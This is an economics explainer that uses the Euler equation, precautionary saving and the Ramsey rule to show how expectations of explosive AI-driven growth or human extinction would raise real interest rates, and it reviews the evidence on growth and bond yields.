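# Saving and the interest rate when the future may be ordinary or transformed

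## How saving decisions tie the interest rate to future marginal utility

A person who saves gives up something now to have something later, and the interest rate determines how much they get. Whether that seems worthwhile depends on what they expect. Someone who expects a poor year will save at almost any rate, while someone who expects a rich one would rather borrow. Economists have studied this connection for about a century, mostly to explain interest rates in economies that grow by a few percent a year. We can use the same reasoning to ask what interest rate would make people content with their saving if they think the future may be radically different from the present.

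In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that bond markets can help forecast the arrival of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. They considered two outcomes, growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year and human extinction, and concluded that the prospect of either would lead people to save less and so raise interest rates. Beliefs about such a technology are often two-peaked, with most of the probability on an ordinary future and a transformed one and little in between. To find the interest rate that goes with these beliefs, economists use the Euler equation, which specifies how much each possible future counts.

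### Utility, curvature and safe loans

Utility measures how well off a person is at a given level of consumption, meaning the goods and services the person uses in a year. Marginal utility, written u'(c), is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It is positive but falls as consumption rises.

The curvature of the utility function, usually written γ, determines how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. In the most common family of utility functions, marginal utility is c^(−γ), where c is consumption. With γ = 1, called logarithmic or "log" utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so doubling consumption halves it. With γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter. People may also care less about utility just because it comes later. To account for this, utility next year is multiplied by the discount factor β = 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the rate of time preference. If β =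 1, utility next year counts as much as utility today.

The real interest rate, r, is the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation. A bond is a loan that its holder can sell. A bond that pays one unit of consumption next year costs 1/(1+r) today, so its price falls when r rises. Since 1997 the US Treasury has sold bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation. Their yields, the average yearly returns to a buyer who holds them to maturity, therefore measure real interest rates fairly directly.

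### Moving one unit from today to next year

A household consumes c0 today and will consume c1 next year, where c1 depends on which future arrives. If it consumes one small unit less today and lends that unit out, it loses u'(c0) in utility today. The loan is safe, so the borrower repays 1+r units next year in every future, and each unit adds u'(c1) to the household's utility. Because nobody knows which future will arrive, the household weights each possible u'(c1) by its probability, which gives the expected marginal utility E[u'(c1)], and multiplies the result by its discount factor β. The expected gain from lending is therefore β(1+r)E[u'(c1)].

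If the gain exceeds the cost, the household should save more. As it does, consumption today shrinks and its marginal utility rises, while consumption next year grows in every future and its marginal utility falls, until the gap has closed. If the cost exceeds the gain, the household should save less or borrow, and the gap closes from the other side. Nobody gains by a further small change in either direction when

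u'(c0) = β(1+r)E[u'(c1)].

This is the Euler equation. For a bond that matures in T years, β and 1+r are each raised to the power T, and consumption in year T replaces c1. Cochrane's *Consumption-Based Model and Overview* uses the same comparison to price all kinds of assets, from government bonds to shares. The investor buys until the marginal utility lost today equals the marginal utility expected from the payoff.

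The equation separates discounting money from discounting utility, which are easy to confuse. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, pointed out that anyone who can borrow and lend at the rate r, however patient or impatient, must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1+r) in a year, since one can be exchanged for the other. The rate at which that person discounts utility can be quite different from r, because a pound may be worth more or less to them in a year than it is now.

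The loan is safe, even though everything around it may be uncertain. In *The theory of interest* (1930), Fisher defined a person's impatience as the percentage preference for a certain dollar now over an equally certain dollar a year later, "even if all the income except that dollar be uncertain." The bondholder knows what the bond will pay but not how much the payment will matter.

### Why the rate has to adjust

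A single household takes the interest rate as given and adjusts its saving. In a whole economy, the interest rate can adjust instead. Suppose everyone becomes convinced that next year will bring great abundance. At the old interest rate, everyone would like to borrow against it and consume more now. Fisher wrote that people whose income is about to grow will promise a relatively large sum out of the increase for a relatively small sum at once. But nobody in this economy wants to lend, and the good news doesn't increase the supply of goods today. Would-be borrowers therefore bid against each other, and the interest rate rises until they no longer want to borrow.

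How far the interest rate rises depends on how eager people are to borrow. Fisher gave the example of a borrower who would pay 20 percent for the first hundred dollars added to this year's income, 15 percent for the next hundred, 10 percent for the third, and only 4 percent for the sixth. At a market rate of 10 percent, this person borrows three hundred dollars. If everyone were like this borrower, the rate would have to reach 20 percent to eliminate the demand for loans.

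The rate at which people, given their beliefs, willingly hold the existing stock of safe bonds is the required interest rate. Rearranging the Euler equation gives it directly:

1 + r = u'(c0) / (β E[u'(c1)]).

Anything that lowers expected marginal utility next year raises the required rate, and anything that raises expected marginal utility lowers it.

The formula treats consumption as fixed, so only the interest rate adjusts. Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, built a model in which this holds exactly. Output arrives without labour or investment and is perishable, so people consume all of it in the period in which it appears. They can trade shares in the sources of output freely, but because they are identical, each chooses an equal share at the equilibrium price. A real economy can shift some goods between dates by building more or fewer factories, and then both consumption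 and the interest rate move. Cochrane argues that the direction of causation between them does not matter for studying the pricing condition, because the Euler equation holds either way. Whether consumption can adjust does matter for predicting how far the rate will move after a piece of news, because the more consumption adjusts, the less the rate has to change.

### An uncertain year, worked through

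Suppose consumption today is 100, with log utility and β = 1. If consumption next year is also certain to be 100, marginal utility is 1/100 on both dates and the required interest rate is zero.

Now suppose that next year's consumption will be either 50 or 150, with equal chances. Average consumption is still 100, but marginal utility will be 1/50 = 0.02 in the poor state and 1/150 = 0.0067 in the rich one. The average of those is 0.0133, a third higher than today's 0.01. The required rate solves 0.01 = (1+r) × 0.0133, which gives r = −25 percent. People are willing to give up 100 units today for a promise of 75 next year because they will receive the 75 even if they have only 50 otherwise. With γ = 2, they would accept a promise of 45.

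The saving condition depends on expected marginal utility, though informal accounts often have people saving until the expected *utility* of consumption is the same today and in the future. Suppose consumption is 100 today and will be 50 or 200 next year with equal chances. Under log utility, halving consumption lowers utility by exactly as much as doubling it raises utility, so expected utility next year equals utility today. The mistaken rule therefore implies that the household has no reason to change its saving at an interest rate of zero. But expected marginal utility is the average of 0.02 and 0.005, or 0.0125, against 0.01 today, so at that rate the household would want to save more. The required rate is −20 percent, even though average consumption rises to 125.

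The required interest rate depends on what an extra unit of consumption would be worth in a given future, not on how good or bad that future is overall. If medicine eliminated all disease next year but left consumption and the value of a further unit of it unchanged, people would be far better off and the required rate would not move. This is also why explosive growth and extinction, though opposite outcomes, push the interest rate in the same direction in Chow and colleagues' account, since a unit saved today would be worth little in either case.

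### Precautionary saving

The fall from zero to −25 percent comes from precautionary saving, the extra saving that people do because future consumption is uncertain. Savers' dislike of risk, the explanation most people would give, is not quite enough to account for this extra saving.

Losing 50 units raises marginal utility by 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.02, while gaining 50 lowers it by only 0.0033. The graph of marginal utility against consumption is convex, steep where consumption is low and flat where it is high, so spreading the outcomes apart raises average marginal utility. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, and Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, worked out when riskier future income leads to more saving, and the condition that matters is convex marginal utility. When utility is quadratic, the graph is a straight line, and the rise and the fall cancel.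 People with quadratic utility would pay to avoid the gamble between 50 and 150, but their required rate stays at zero.

Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, distinguished risk aversion, which is how much a person dislikes uncertainty and would turn away from it, from prudence, which is the propensity to prepare for it. Kimball measured the strength of prudence by the certain loss that would have the same effect on saving as the risk does. In the example this loss is 25, because a household sure of consuming 75 next year has the same expected marginal utility, 0.0133, as one facing the gamble, and so has the same incentive to save. The certain loss that would lower expected utility as much as the gamble is smaller, about 13.4, because a sure 86.6 gives the same expected log utility as an even chance of 50 or 150. A household expecting the sure 86.6 would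 require an interest rate of −13.4 percent, compared with −25 percent for one facing the gamble, even though both have the same expected utility next year.

The real rate is −25 percent only because the people in the example cannot store anything. If they had a warehouse in which goods keep perfectly, nobody would lend at a loss. They would store about 11 of their 100 units, consume 89 today, and have 61 or 161 to consume next year, and the Euler equation would hold at an interest rate of zero. Their precautionary motive is the same as before, but with storage it increases the amount they save.

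Sandmo distinguished between risk to income and risk to savings, which matters once the safety of bonds is in doubt. Kenneth Boulding had written that a man with an uncertain job will save more than a man with a safe one. Alfred Marshall had blamed insecurity for the thriftlessness of early times, when a peasant who built up a little wealth could expect someone stronger to take it. They can both be right, because Boulding was describing uncertain income, which savings cushion against, and Marshall was describing uncertainty about the savings themselves. Risk to savings has two opposing effects, since the chance of loss discourages saving while the danger of ending up with very little encourages it. In the model Sandmo analysed, where savings are the only source of future consumption, the net effect depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Greater risk to savings raises saving if γ is above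 1, lowers it if γ is below 1, and leaves it unchanged with log utility.

In ordinary times, economy-wide risk has a small precautionary effect on the interest rate. Chow and colleagues give the standard formula for consumption growth that follows a lognormal distribution, which has a single peak. In this formula, uncertainty lowers the interest rate by half the variance of growth times γ squared. If annual growth has a standard deviation of about two percentage points and γ is 1, the reduction is 0.02 of a percentage point. The formula does not fit two-peaked beliefs, which place much of their probability far from the average. For these, one has to return to the Euler equation and add up the marginal utilities state by state.

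The stochastic discount factor, a term from finance, makes the adding up easier. It is discounted marginal utility in a possible future state divided by marginal utility today, or βu'(c1)/u'(c0). In the gamble between 50 and 150, it is 2 in the poor state and two thirds in the rich one. Multiplying it by the probability of each state, one half, gives today's price of a unit that arrives only in that state: 1 for the poor state and a third for the rich one. A safe bond pays one unit in both states, so it costs 1.33 and returns −25 percent. A claim on everything the economy will produce next year costs 100 and pays 100 on average, so its average return is zero. It costs less than the bond per unit of average payoff because most of its payoff comes when people need it least.

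### Origins and evidence

Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. One step in his answer was that, along the best path, marginal utility falls at a proportionate rate equal to the interest rate. This is the Euler equation without uncertainty. Ramsey also began without time preference, which he thought "ethically indefensible" and attributed to weakness of imagination. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, finds in Ramsey's analysis the essence of theories of household saving that other economists published some thirty years later. Ramsey regretted leaving out disasters such as wars and earthquakes, which he noted could make the interest rate negative because they destroy the principal along with the interest. Two years after Ramsey's article, Fisher made a person's impatience depend on the size, timing and risk of future income, and required the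 loan market to clear in every period.

In 1978, Lucas put the expectation into the equation and used it to price assets, and Robert Hall used the equation to test whether households behave as it predicts. If they do, and the real interest rate is constant, marginal utility next year should differ from marginal utility this year only by a steady trend and an unpredictable error. Nothing known today should then help predict how consumption will change. Hall (1987), in *Consumption*, reviewed the idea's first decade. In his own data, past income had little power to predict consumption, but recent changes in the stock market had some, so the theory failed by the strict statistical standard. Later studies found larger departures. Hall and Frederic Mishkin, using data on American families' spending on food, estimated that about 20 percent of consumption follows current income rather than long-run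 prospects. Fumio Hayashi estimated that 15 percent of Japanese households were unable to borrow as they would like.

For a household that cannot borrow, the equation becomes an inequality. Marginal utility today exceeds the discounted expected value of waiting, so the household would consume more now if it could borrow. News of coming abundance makes it want to borrow still more, but because it can't, the interest rate doesn't change. Beliefs therefore affect bond yields through the people who hold bonds or could sell them. Most studies in Hall's survey found that only a minority of households were unable to borrow, but this evidence comes from fluctuations in ordinary incomes, not from beliefs about a transformed future.

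### Assumptions that matter later

The basic model has a single representative household, whose consumption stands for everyone's. This simplification works when everyone's consumption rises and falls together. But if a transformation would enrich some people and not others, the interest rate depends on the marginal utility of the people who own bonds, and average consumption can be a poor guide to their marginal utility.

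Everyone in the model also holds the same beliefs, so E[u'(c1)] has one value. If investors disagree, the interest rate depends on what each believes and how much money each has.

Bonds in the model pay in every state. But if a government defaulted or a transformation ended property rights, the bond would pay nothing in that future. That future would then add nothing to the gain from saving, however much people in it would value an extra unit. Chow and colleagues include the probability of survival in their version of the condition for the same reason.

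Finally, this reasoning assumes that people get utility only from their own consumption. People who care mainly about consuming more than their neighbours would get little lasting satisfaction from a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally. Their marginal utility would stay high during the boom, so they would have no reason to save less beforehand.

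## Faster growth that everyone expects

The simplest case is one in which everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. Expected marginal utility in the Euler equation is then just next year's marginal utility, so the required interest rate depends only on growth, the curvature of utility and time preference. Economists agree on this formula, but those who have tested it against historical data disagree about whether it holds.

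### The Ramsey rule

Let consumption grow at the rate g, so that c1 = (1+g)c0. Since marginal utility is c^(−γ), dividing today's marginal utility by next year's gives (1+g)^γ. With β = 1/(1+ρ), the Euler equation becomes

1 + r = (1+ρ)(1+g)^γ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of 1+x is close to x when x is small, so approximately

r = ρ + γg.

Under the Ramsey rule, a lender wants compensation for waiting and for the fall in marginal utility that comes with growth. One percent of growth lowers marginal utility by about γ percent.

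With ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, gives 31 percent. With γ = 2, the two rates are 5 and 61 percent. These figures are exact if growth and interest compound continuously. With annual compounding, they are still close at 2 percent growth but rough at 30 percent, where the exact rates are 31.3 percent for γ = 1 and 70.7 percent for γ = 2.

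A longer bond's yield depends on average growth until the bond matures. Suppose everyone learned that growth would be 2 percent a year for five years and 30 percent a year for the next five. With γ = 1, the five-year yield would stay at 3 percent, while the ten-year yield would jump to 17 percent, the average of 3 and 31. An existing ten-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity would lose nearly three quarters of its value that day, five years before growth picked up. Basil Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, made a similar point in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast. He said that interest rates rise once people expect the technology, whereas wages would fall only after it had arrived.

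The basic model is very simple, but its main prediction survives several changes, which Chow and colleagues collect. If households face uninsurable risks to their own incomes, and these risks do not vary with the state of the economy, the interest rate is lower by a constant but rises just as steeply with growth. In a model where each generation lives for two periods and has log utility, the rate still rises one for one with growth. Even if consumers ignore the coming boom, bond prices can reflect it as long as traders expect it. The prediction fails when growth does not lower marginal utility, for instance because people care about their consumption relative to others' or because new goods keep appearing.

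### Which value of γ

Papers on this subject use the letter σ for two different quantities. Some economists use it for what this report calls γ. Others, including Chow and colleagues, use it for the inverse, 1/γ, which they call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. This elasticity measures how readily people move consumption from one date to another when the interest rate changes. Their version of the rule is r = ρ + g/σ. The two conventions agree with log utility, but with σ = 2, ρ = 1 percent and growth of 30 percent, the first gives an interest rate of 61 percent and the second gives 16 percent.

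Economists usually set the elasticity between 0.2 and 2, according to Chow and colleagues, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5. For 30 percent growth, that range implies an interest rate anywhere from 16 to 151 percent. Rates in ordinary times help to narrow the range. With γ = 5, even 2 percent growth would require a real rate of 11 percent, far above safe real rates in rich countries. In the interview, Halperin put the US ten-year real yield at about 1.8 percent and the thirty-year yield at about 2.6 percent. Some studies of household behaviour imply still higher curvature. Michael Best and colleagues, studying mortgage borrowers, estimated an elasticity of 0.1, or γ = 10, at which 2 percent growth would require a rate of 21 percent.

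So either γ is fairly low or something else holds safe rates down, such as precautionary saving or a special demand for safe bonds. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle. Part of the difficulty is that γ in the basic model measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. More general models with recursive preferences separate the two, and in them the dislike of uneven consumption determines how strongly the interest rate responds to growth.

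### When people can invest

So far consumption has been fixed, as in Lucas's economy. Now suppose people can build machines, houses and data centres. The return on capital is what one more unit of it adds to output in a year, after wear and tear. With no uncertainty, nobody would lend at 5 percent if a machine returned 10 percent, or build the machine if lending paid more. The interest rate must therefore equal the return on capital and also satisfy the Euler equation, and consumption today adjusts until both conditions hold.

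Suppose utility is logarithmic, β = 1, and consumption will be 100 this year and 130 next year if nobody changes their investment plans. If plans cannot change, the interest rate is 30 percent. If people can instead invest more or less than planned at a constant return of 10 percent, they cut investment, because loans pay 30 percent. They consume more now, until consumption is 109 this year and 120 next year and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the return is 50 percent, they invest more, consume 93 this year and 140 next year, and the interest rate is 50 percent. In practice, the return falls as people invest more and rises as they invest less, so the interest rate ends up between 30 percent and the return on the investment they had planned.

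The Ramsey rule holds in all three cases, with growth of 30, 10 and 50 percent. But in the last two, the return on capital determined the interest rate, and consumption growth adjusted to match, so we can't tell from the rule alone whether consumption growth determines the interest rate or the reverse. The example also shows that when capital becomes more productive, the interest rate can rise even while people save more.

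Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has described both channels. He expects firms to demand more capital to take advantage of AI, while households that expect better wages may save less (quoted in Christensen and Rudebusch, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, 2026). The five biggest builders of AI data centres will spend more than a trillion dollars on AI over 2025 and 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Progress and peril* (2026). This spending can raise interest rates even if nobody expects growth of anything like 30 percent, so a modest rise in rates is weak evidence that investors expect such growth.

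Stephen Miran, when he was a Fed governor, and Kevin Warsh, the current chair, have argued the opposite. They expect AI to expand what the economy can produce and push down costs, so the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation. That could work if supply grows faster than demand. But the Ramsey rule concerns people who want to spend their future income before the extra goods exist, and if they do so on a large scale, demand grows first. The last American productivity boom gives the Miran-Warsh view little support. Klein (2026) notes in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, compared with 1.7 percent before, and that real interest rates rose during the boom from a level already higher than today's. This is only one episode, and investors did not know in advance how long the boom would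 last.

### Evidence from bonds and forecasts

Testing the Ramsey rule requires measures of the real interest rate and of the growth that people expected at the time. The November 2023 version of Chow and colleagues' paper uses two sets of data on interest rates. The first is yields on ten-year inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, including Britain since 1985 and the United States since 1999. The second is yields on ordinary ten-year government bonds, minus the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. These forecasts come from three decades of surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, covering 89 countries. Chow and colleagues also subtract an estimate of default risk from both sets, based on the price of insurance against default.

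The same surveys provided ten-year forecasts of GDP and consumption growth. Chow and colleagues estimated how much higher the real rate was for each additional percentage point of expected growth. If the basic model is right, this slope estimates γ. They estimated it first using the levels of the two variables and then using changes from one survey to the next, over two years and over five years.

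| Rise in the real rate per point of expected growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds less forecast inflation, GDP | Ordinary bonds less forecast inflation, consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

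All sixteen slopes are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5 percent level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because errors in estimating default risk affect the levels most. The twelve slopes for changes average 0.53. If that were the true γ, growth of 30 percent would imply a real rate of about 17 percent rather than 31 percent.

Expected growth nevertheless explains little of the variation in interest rates. It accounts for 21 to 27 percent of the variation in the level of inflation-linked yields, about 1 percent in the larger sample, and 1 to 10 percent of the variation in changes. Chow and colleagues accept that many other factors must be moving real rates.

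They attribute the small slopes in the larger sample partly to imprecise measures of inflation expectations and default risk, which matter more in emerging markets. But random errors in the measured interest rate would make the slope harder to estimate, not systematically smaller. Errors that move with growth could shrink it, as when bad news about a country's prospects raises its default risk and the adjustment for that risk removes too little of the resulting rise in the interest rate. Errors in measured growth expectations would also pull the slope toward zero, and bond traders may not share the forecasters' views.

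None of this establishes that expected growth causes higher interest rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test that using the value of new patents, which Leonid Kogan and colleagues had estimated from stock prices. News of a valuable invention should raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to, say, monetary policy, so if real rates rise after such news, higher expected growth is a plausible cause. The introduction to the 2023 version says the test succeeded, but the section on patents has the words "In progress" instead of estimates. The published figures in that version therefore support an association, but the main evidence for the causal claim is missing. By December 2024 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract still made the causal claim.

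### Studies that find little or no link

Several studies using much longer data series point the other way. James Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, used data going back to the nineteenth century and found a much weaker relationship between growth and real rates than most economists believed. Claudio Borio and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Low for So Long?*, examined 19 countries since 1870. They found the expected relationships between real rates and the usual determinants of saving and investment in some periods, especially recent decades, but not over the whole sample. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided with changes in monetary regimes, such as the end of the gold standard.

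Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, compared American real rates since 1890 with more than 20 possible causes. Measures of the population's age and of growth in hours worked were related to real rates roughly as theory predicts, but productivity growth was not. Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing (2024), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates*, found that real rates have been falling since the Renaissance by an average of about 1.6 hundredths of a percentage point a year, or some 11 points over seven centuries. Over the same period, growth in living standards in the richest countries rose from almost nothing to around 2 percent a year, so the Ramsey rule with constant ρ and γ would have predicted a rise in real rates.

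Chow and colleagues object mainly to how expected inflation is measured. Inflation-linked bonds are too recent to provide long histories of real yields, so researchers usually take nominal yields and subtract a forecast computed from past inflation. In September 2023, when American inflation was falling quickly, a simple forecast of this kind would have put inflation over the next year at about 3.7 percent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. A one-year bond yielding 5 percent would have had a real yield of 1.3 percent by the first method and 2.3 percent by the second, a gap as large as many of the movements researchers are trying to explain.

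Old government bonds were also less safe. Schmelzing's estimates of real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect lenders were worried about default. If the risk of default declined over the centuries, some of the long fall in measured rates reflects lower risk rather than a lower return on safe loans. People may also have become more patient, which means a lower ρ in the Ramsey rule.

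Over a few years, interest rates can also affect growth. When a central bank raises its interest rate, prices and wages take time to respond, so the real rate rises too, people spend less, and output falls. The Euler equation can still hold, because consumption drops at once and then grows faster from its lower level. But a researcher who compares interest rates with growth in the same year will see high rates alongside a recession. Over ten or twenty years, prices have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on interest rates should dominate.

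These objections do not explain away all the contrary evidence. Lunsford and West looked at slow movements over decades, where business cycles and temporary errors in inflation forecasts should largely average out, and still found no positive link between real interest rates and productivity. However, their data contain only a few such long swings, so a true relationship could be hard to detect. Inflation-linked bonds measure real rates better, but they cover a period with even fewer long swings.

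### How far the evidence can be stretched

Chow and colleagues also compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields generally preceded faster growth. But the American series starts in 1999, so by the end of 2022 only four year-end yields had a full 20 years of growth after them. Any two of those 20-year periods share at least 17 years, so together they amount to little more than one observation. The regressions on five-year changes have a milder form of the same problem. The paper's standard errors allow for correlation over time, but do not by themselves account for countries moving together, as happened in the 2008 financial crisis.

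Shared trends are another difficulty, because two series that both decline for thirty years will be correlated whether or not one affects the other. In the decades before the pandemic, productivity growth slowed while real rates fell, but as Christensen and Rudebusch note, populations were also ageing, capital goods were getting cheaper and emerging economies were saving heavily as a precaution. The regressions on levels cannot separate these influences from growth. The regressions on changes do not remove common shocks, but they do remove any steady trend common to all countries, so their positive slopes are the better evidence.

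Another bias probably makes the slopes too small for this question. Investors can lend abroad, so a country's interest rate depends partly on growth elsewhere. *r without g* applies this to Europe, which could face higher interest rates because of AI-driven growth in the rest of the world even if it adopted AI slowly. When capital moves freely and one country's prospects improve, only part of the effect appears in its own interest rate, and the rest is spread over its trading partners. If growth accelerated everywhere at once, the effect could not be spread this way, so rates could rise by more than 0.53 points for each point of growth.

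The largest gap between the data and the scenario is in growth rates. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues left out cases in which the ten-year growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that the slopes stay positive with those cases included. In the scenario, growth rises from 2 to 30 percent, a change of 28 points. At 30 percent a year, consumption would be almost fourteen times as high after a decade. The rule is reliable only if γ stays the same over that whole range, and these data cannot be used to test whether it does.

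Seth Benzell, one of the interviewers, raised an intermediate case in which AI takes over at least half of all jobs without producing explosive growth. Heavy saving around the world might then meet the extra demand for capital before interest rates rose much. Halperin replied that the argument was about much more extreme outcomes. Even for those, he would not convert a given interest rate into a probability, and he said the prediction was about the direction of rates. But he said a safe real rate above 10 percent would convince him that investors expected extraordinary growth.

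## A chance that humanity does not survive

People want to borrow if they expect to be much richer next year, or if they think humanity may not survive until then. Suppose that humanity dies out before next year with probability p, and that otherwise life goes on as before. This is the simplest two-peaked belief, because people are alive in only one of the two futures.

### Putting a zero in the Euler equation

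A unit of consumption saved for next year adds u'(c1) to utility if people are alive to enjoy it and nothing if they aren't. Expected marginal utility next year is therefore (1−p)u'(c1) + p × 0, and the Euler equation becomes

u'(c0) = β(1+r)(1−p)u'(c1).

Let r0 be the required interest rate without any risk of extinction, so that 1 + r0 = u'(c0)/(βu'(c1)). Then

1 + r = (1+r0)/(1−p).

Lenders collect only if humanity survives, so the payment in that future has to be larger by the factor 1/(1−p).

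| Chance of extinction within the year | Required rate if r0 = 0 | Required rate if r0 = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 106% |

Adding the probability of extinction to the interest rate is accurate enough for small risks but not for large ones. In the last row, it would give a rate of 53 percent instead of 106 percent.

In the online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained the 50 percent case with a loan. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest will repay $5 on average, since half the time nobody will be around to repay anything. They will repay $10 on average only if they owe $20, an interest rate of 100 percent.

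A given risk of extinction multiplies 1 + r0 by the same factor whatever the curvature γ is, whereas the effect of faster growth depends on γ. The factor also does not depend on how bad people think extinction would be, provided they cannot change its probability. With log utility, an extinction risk of about 22 percent raises the one-year rate as much as knowing for certain that growth will be 30 percent instead of 2 percent.

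A chance of extinction raises the required interest rate, because extinction enters the formula as a zero when nobody exists to consume. Treating it instead as the limit of a terrible year, in which consumption falls to zero, gives the opposite answer, because marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption is 100 today and has a 10 percent chance of falling to 1, the required rate under log utility is about −91 percent, compared with +11 percent for a 10 percent chance of extinction.

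Lenders can't avoid the risk of extinction by buying a different asset. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make the return on both shares and bonds −100 percent. The risk of extinction therefore can't help explain why shares have returned more than bonds. Some economists attribute that difference to the danger of disasters that hurt shares more than bonds.

### Why extinction risk works like impatience

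In the Euler equation, p appears only in the product β(1−p). Someone who does not discount the future but sees a 10 percent risk of extinction therefore makes the same choices as someone who is sure of survival and has a β of 0.9. If the danger passed, however, only the first person would start to save more.

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Menahem Yaari (1965) studied a person who does not know how long they will live. If the person has no heirs or insurance, the yearly risk of death adds to the rate at which they discount future utility.

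Economists who advise governments apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. Even someone who shares Ramsey's objection to time preference can discount later utility because the people who would enjoy it may never exist. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, discounted utility by 0.1 percent a year for this reason. That rate corresponds to a chance of about 9.5 percent that humanity dies out within a century.

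### Planning for the futures in which people survive

Some people find this perverse. They argue that if humanity dies out, it won't matter what anyone saved or borrowed, so a sensible person should plan for the futures in which humanity survives. In those futures, borrowers still have to repay. On this view, the risk of extinction should not affect saving at all.

The Euler equation already includes the futures in which humanity survives, with weight 1−p. The argument for planning only for those futures leaves out the fact that people enjoy today's consumption whether or not humanity survives. Suppose utility is logarithmic, β = 1, consumption is 100 in both years and the risk of extinction is 50 percent. Borrowing one unit at 50 percent interest adds 0.01 to utility today. Repaying 1.5 units next year lowers utility by 0.015, but only if humanity survives. The borrower ends up 0.005 behind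 if humanity survives and 0.01 ahead if it does not, an average gain of 0.0025. Someone who plans only for survival counts just the loss of 0.005 and turns the loan down, giving no value to the extra consumption they would enjoy this year if humanity does not survive.

The argument does hold for people who value only what happens if humanity survives. A foundation that cares solely about the distant future gains nothing from spending today if the world then ends. Both sides of its Euler equation therefore have weight 1−p, which cancels, so the risk gives it no reason to save less. But if it can spend money on reducing the risk, it may want that money now. Chow and colleagues recommend that philanthropists who expect dangerous AI sooner than bond prices imply consider borrowing at today's rates to pay for work on AI safety. They add that this does not depend on other investors ever agreeing.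 A bet that interest rates will rise pays off only if other investors change their minds, and bond prices move, before extinction.

A better reason to doubt that households would react much is that they lose little by ignoring a modest risk. Suppose a household has 3,000 units to spread over 30 years at zero interest, with log utility and β = 1. It learns that humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out at the end of the tenth year. The best plan is to consume about 107 units a year for ten years and 96 a year afterwards. If the household consumes 100 units every year instead, the loss of utility is the same as from giving up an eighth of 1 percent of its consumption each year. With a 50 percent risk, the best plan is 150 units a year followed by 75, and ignoring the danger is equivalent to giving up 6 percent of consumption. So households might well neglect the smaller risk and leave bond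 traders to price it, even though the formula gives an interest rate of 11 percent over the dangerous year.

### When one person dies

Most of the evidence comes from people who have reason to fear for their own lives, but one person's death differs from extinction in several ways that affect the interest rate. For example, people can leave their savings to their heirs, so someone who cares about their heirs' consumption as much as their own has little reason to save less. Extinction removes this motive to save because the heirs die too.

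A person without heirs can buy an annuity, which pays an income for as long as they live. Suppose 100 people each put 100 units into a common pool, and each has a 10 percent chance of dying within the year. If ten die and the pool earns no interest, the 90 survivors share 10,000 units, or about 111 each, so they earn the 11.1 percent that the formula requires even though the market interest rate is zero. Yaari showed that when people can buy fair annuities like this, the risk of death no longer affects their saving decision. Pooling can't provide this extra return when the risk is extinction, because either everyone collects or nobody does. Borrowers would have to pay the extra 11 percent.

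When one lender dies, others go on lending, so the interest rate changes only if many people lose their reason to save at the same time.

### Life expectancy and saving

Even for a single person, theory does not settle whether a longer life means more saving. People who expect to reach old age need savings for years when they earn little, but people who expect to stay healthy can work longer and may need less. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* (Baranov and Kohler, 2017) measured the net effect in rural Malawi, where AIDS had been the main cause of death among adults.

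The Malawian government began offering free treatment at nine clinics in 2004, and nearly 300 clinics provided it by the end of 2010. Treatment reached the clinics nearest the study villages shortly before the 2008 survey. Baranov and Kohler followed the same people from 2006 to 2010 and compared changes in saving between those who lived near these clinics and those who lived farther away. Living 6 kilometres closer to a clinic (the average distance was 9) raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points. It also raised their children's schooling by 0.3 years and their own expected lifespan by 6 years. Baranov and Kohler calculate that each extra year of life expectancy raised the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points.

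The effects were similar among people who had tested negative for HIV, so they did not come only from patients recovering their health. Better mental health may explain some of the effects. The savings measure covers money but not land or large animals. The survey also collected no savings data before 2006, so Baranov and Kohler had to estimate earlier figures to check whether people near the clinics were already starting to save more.

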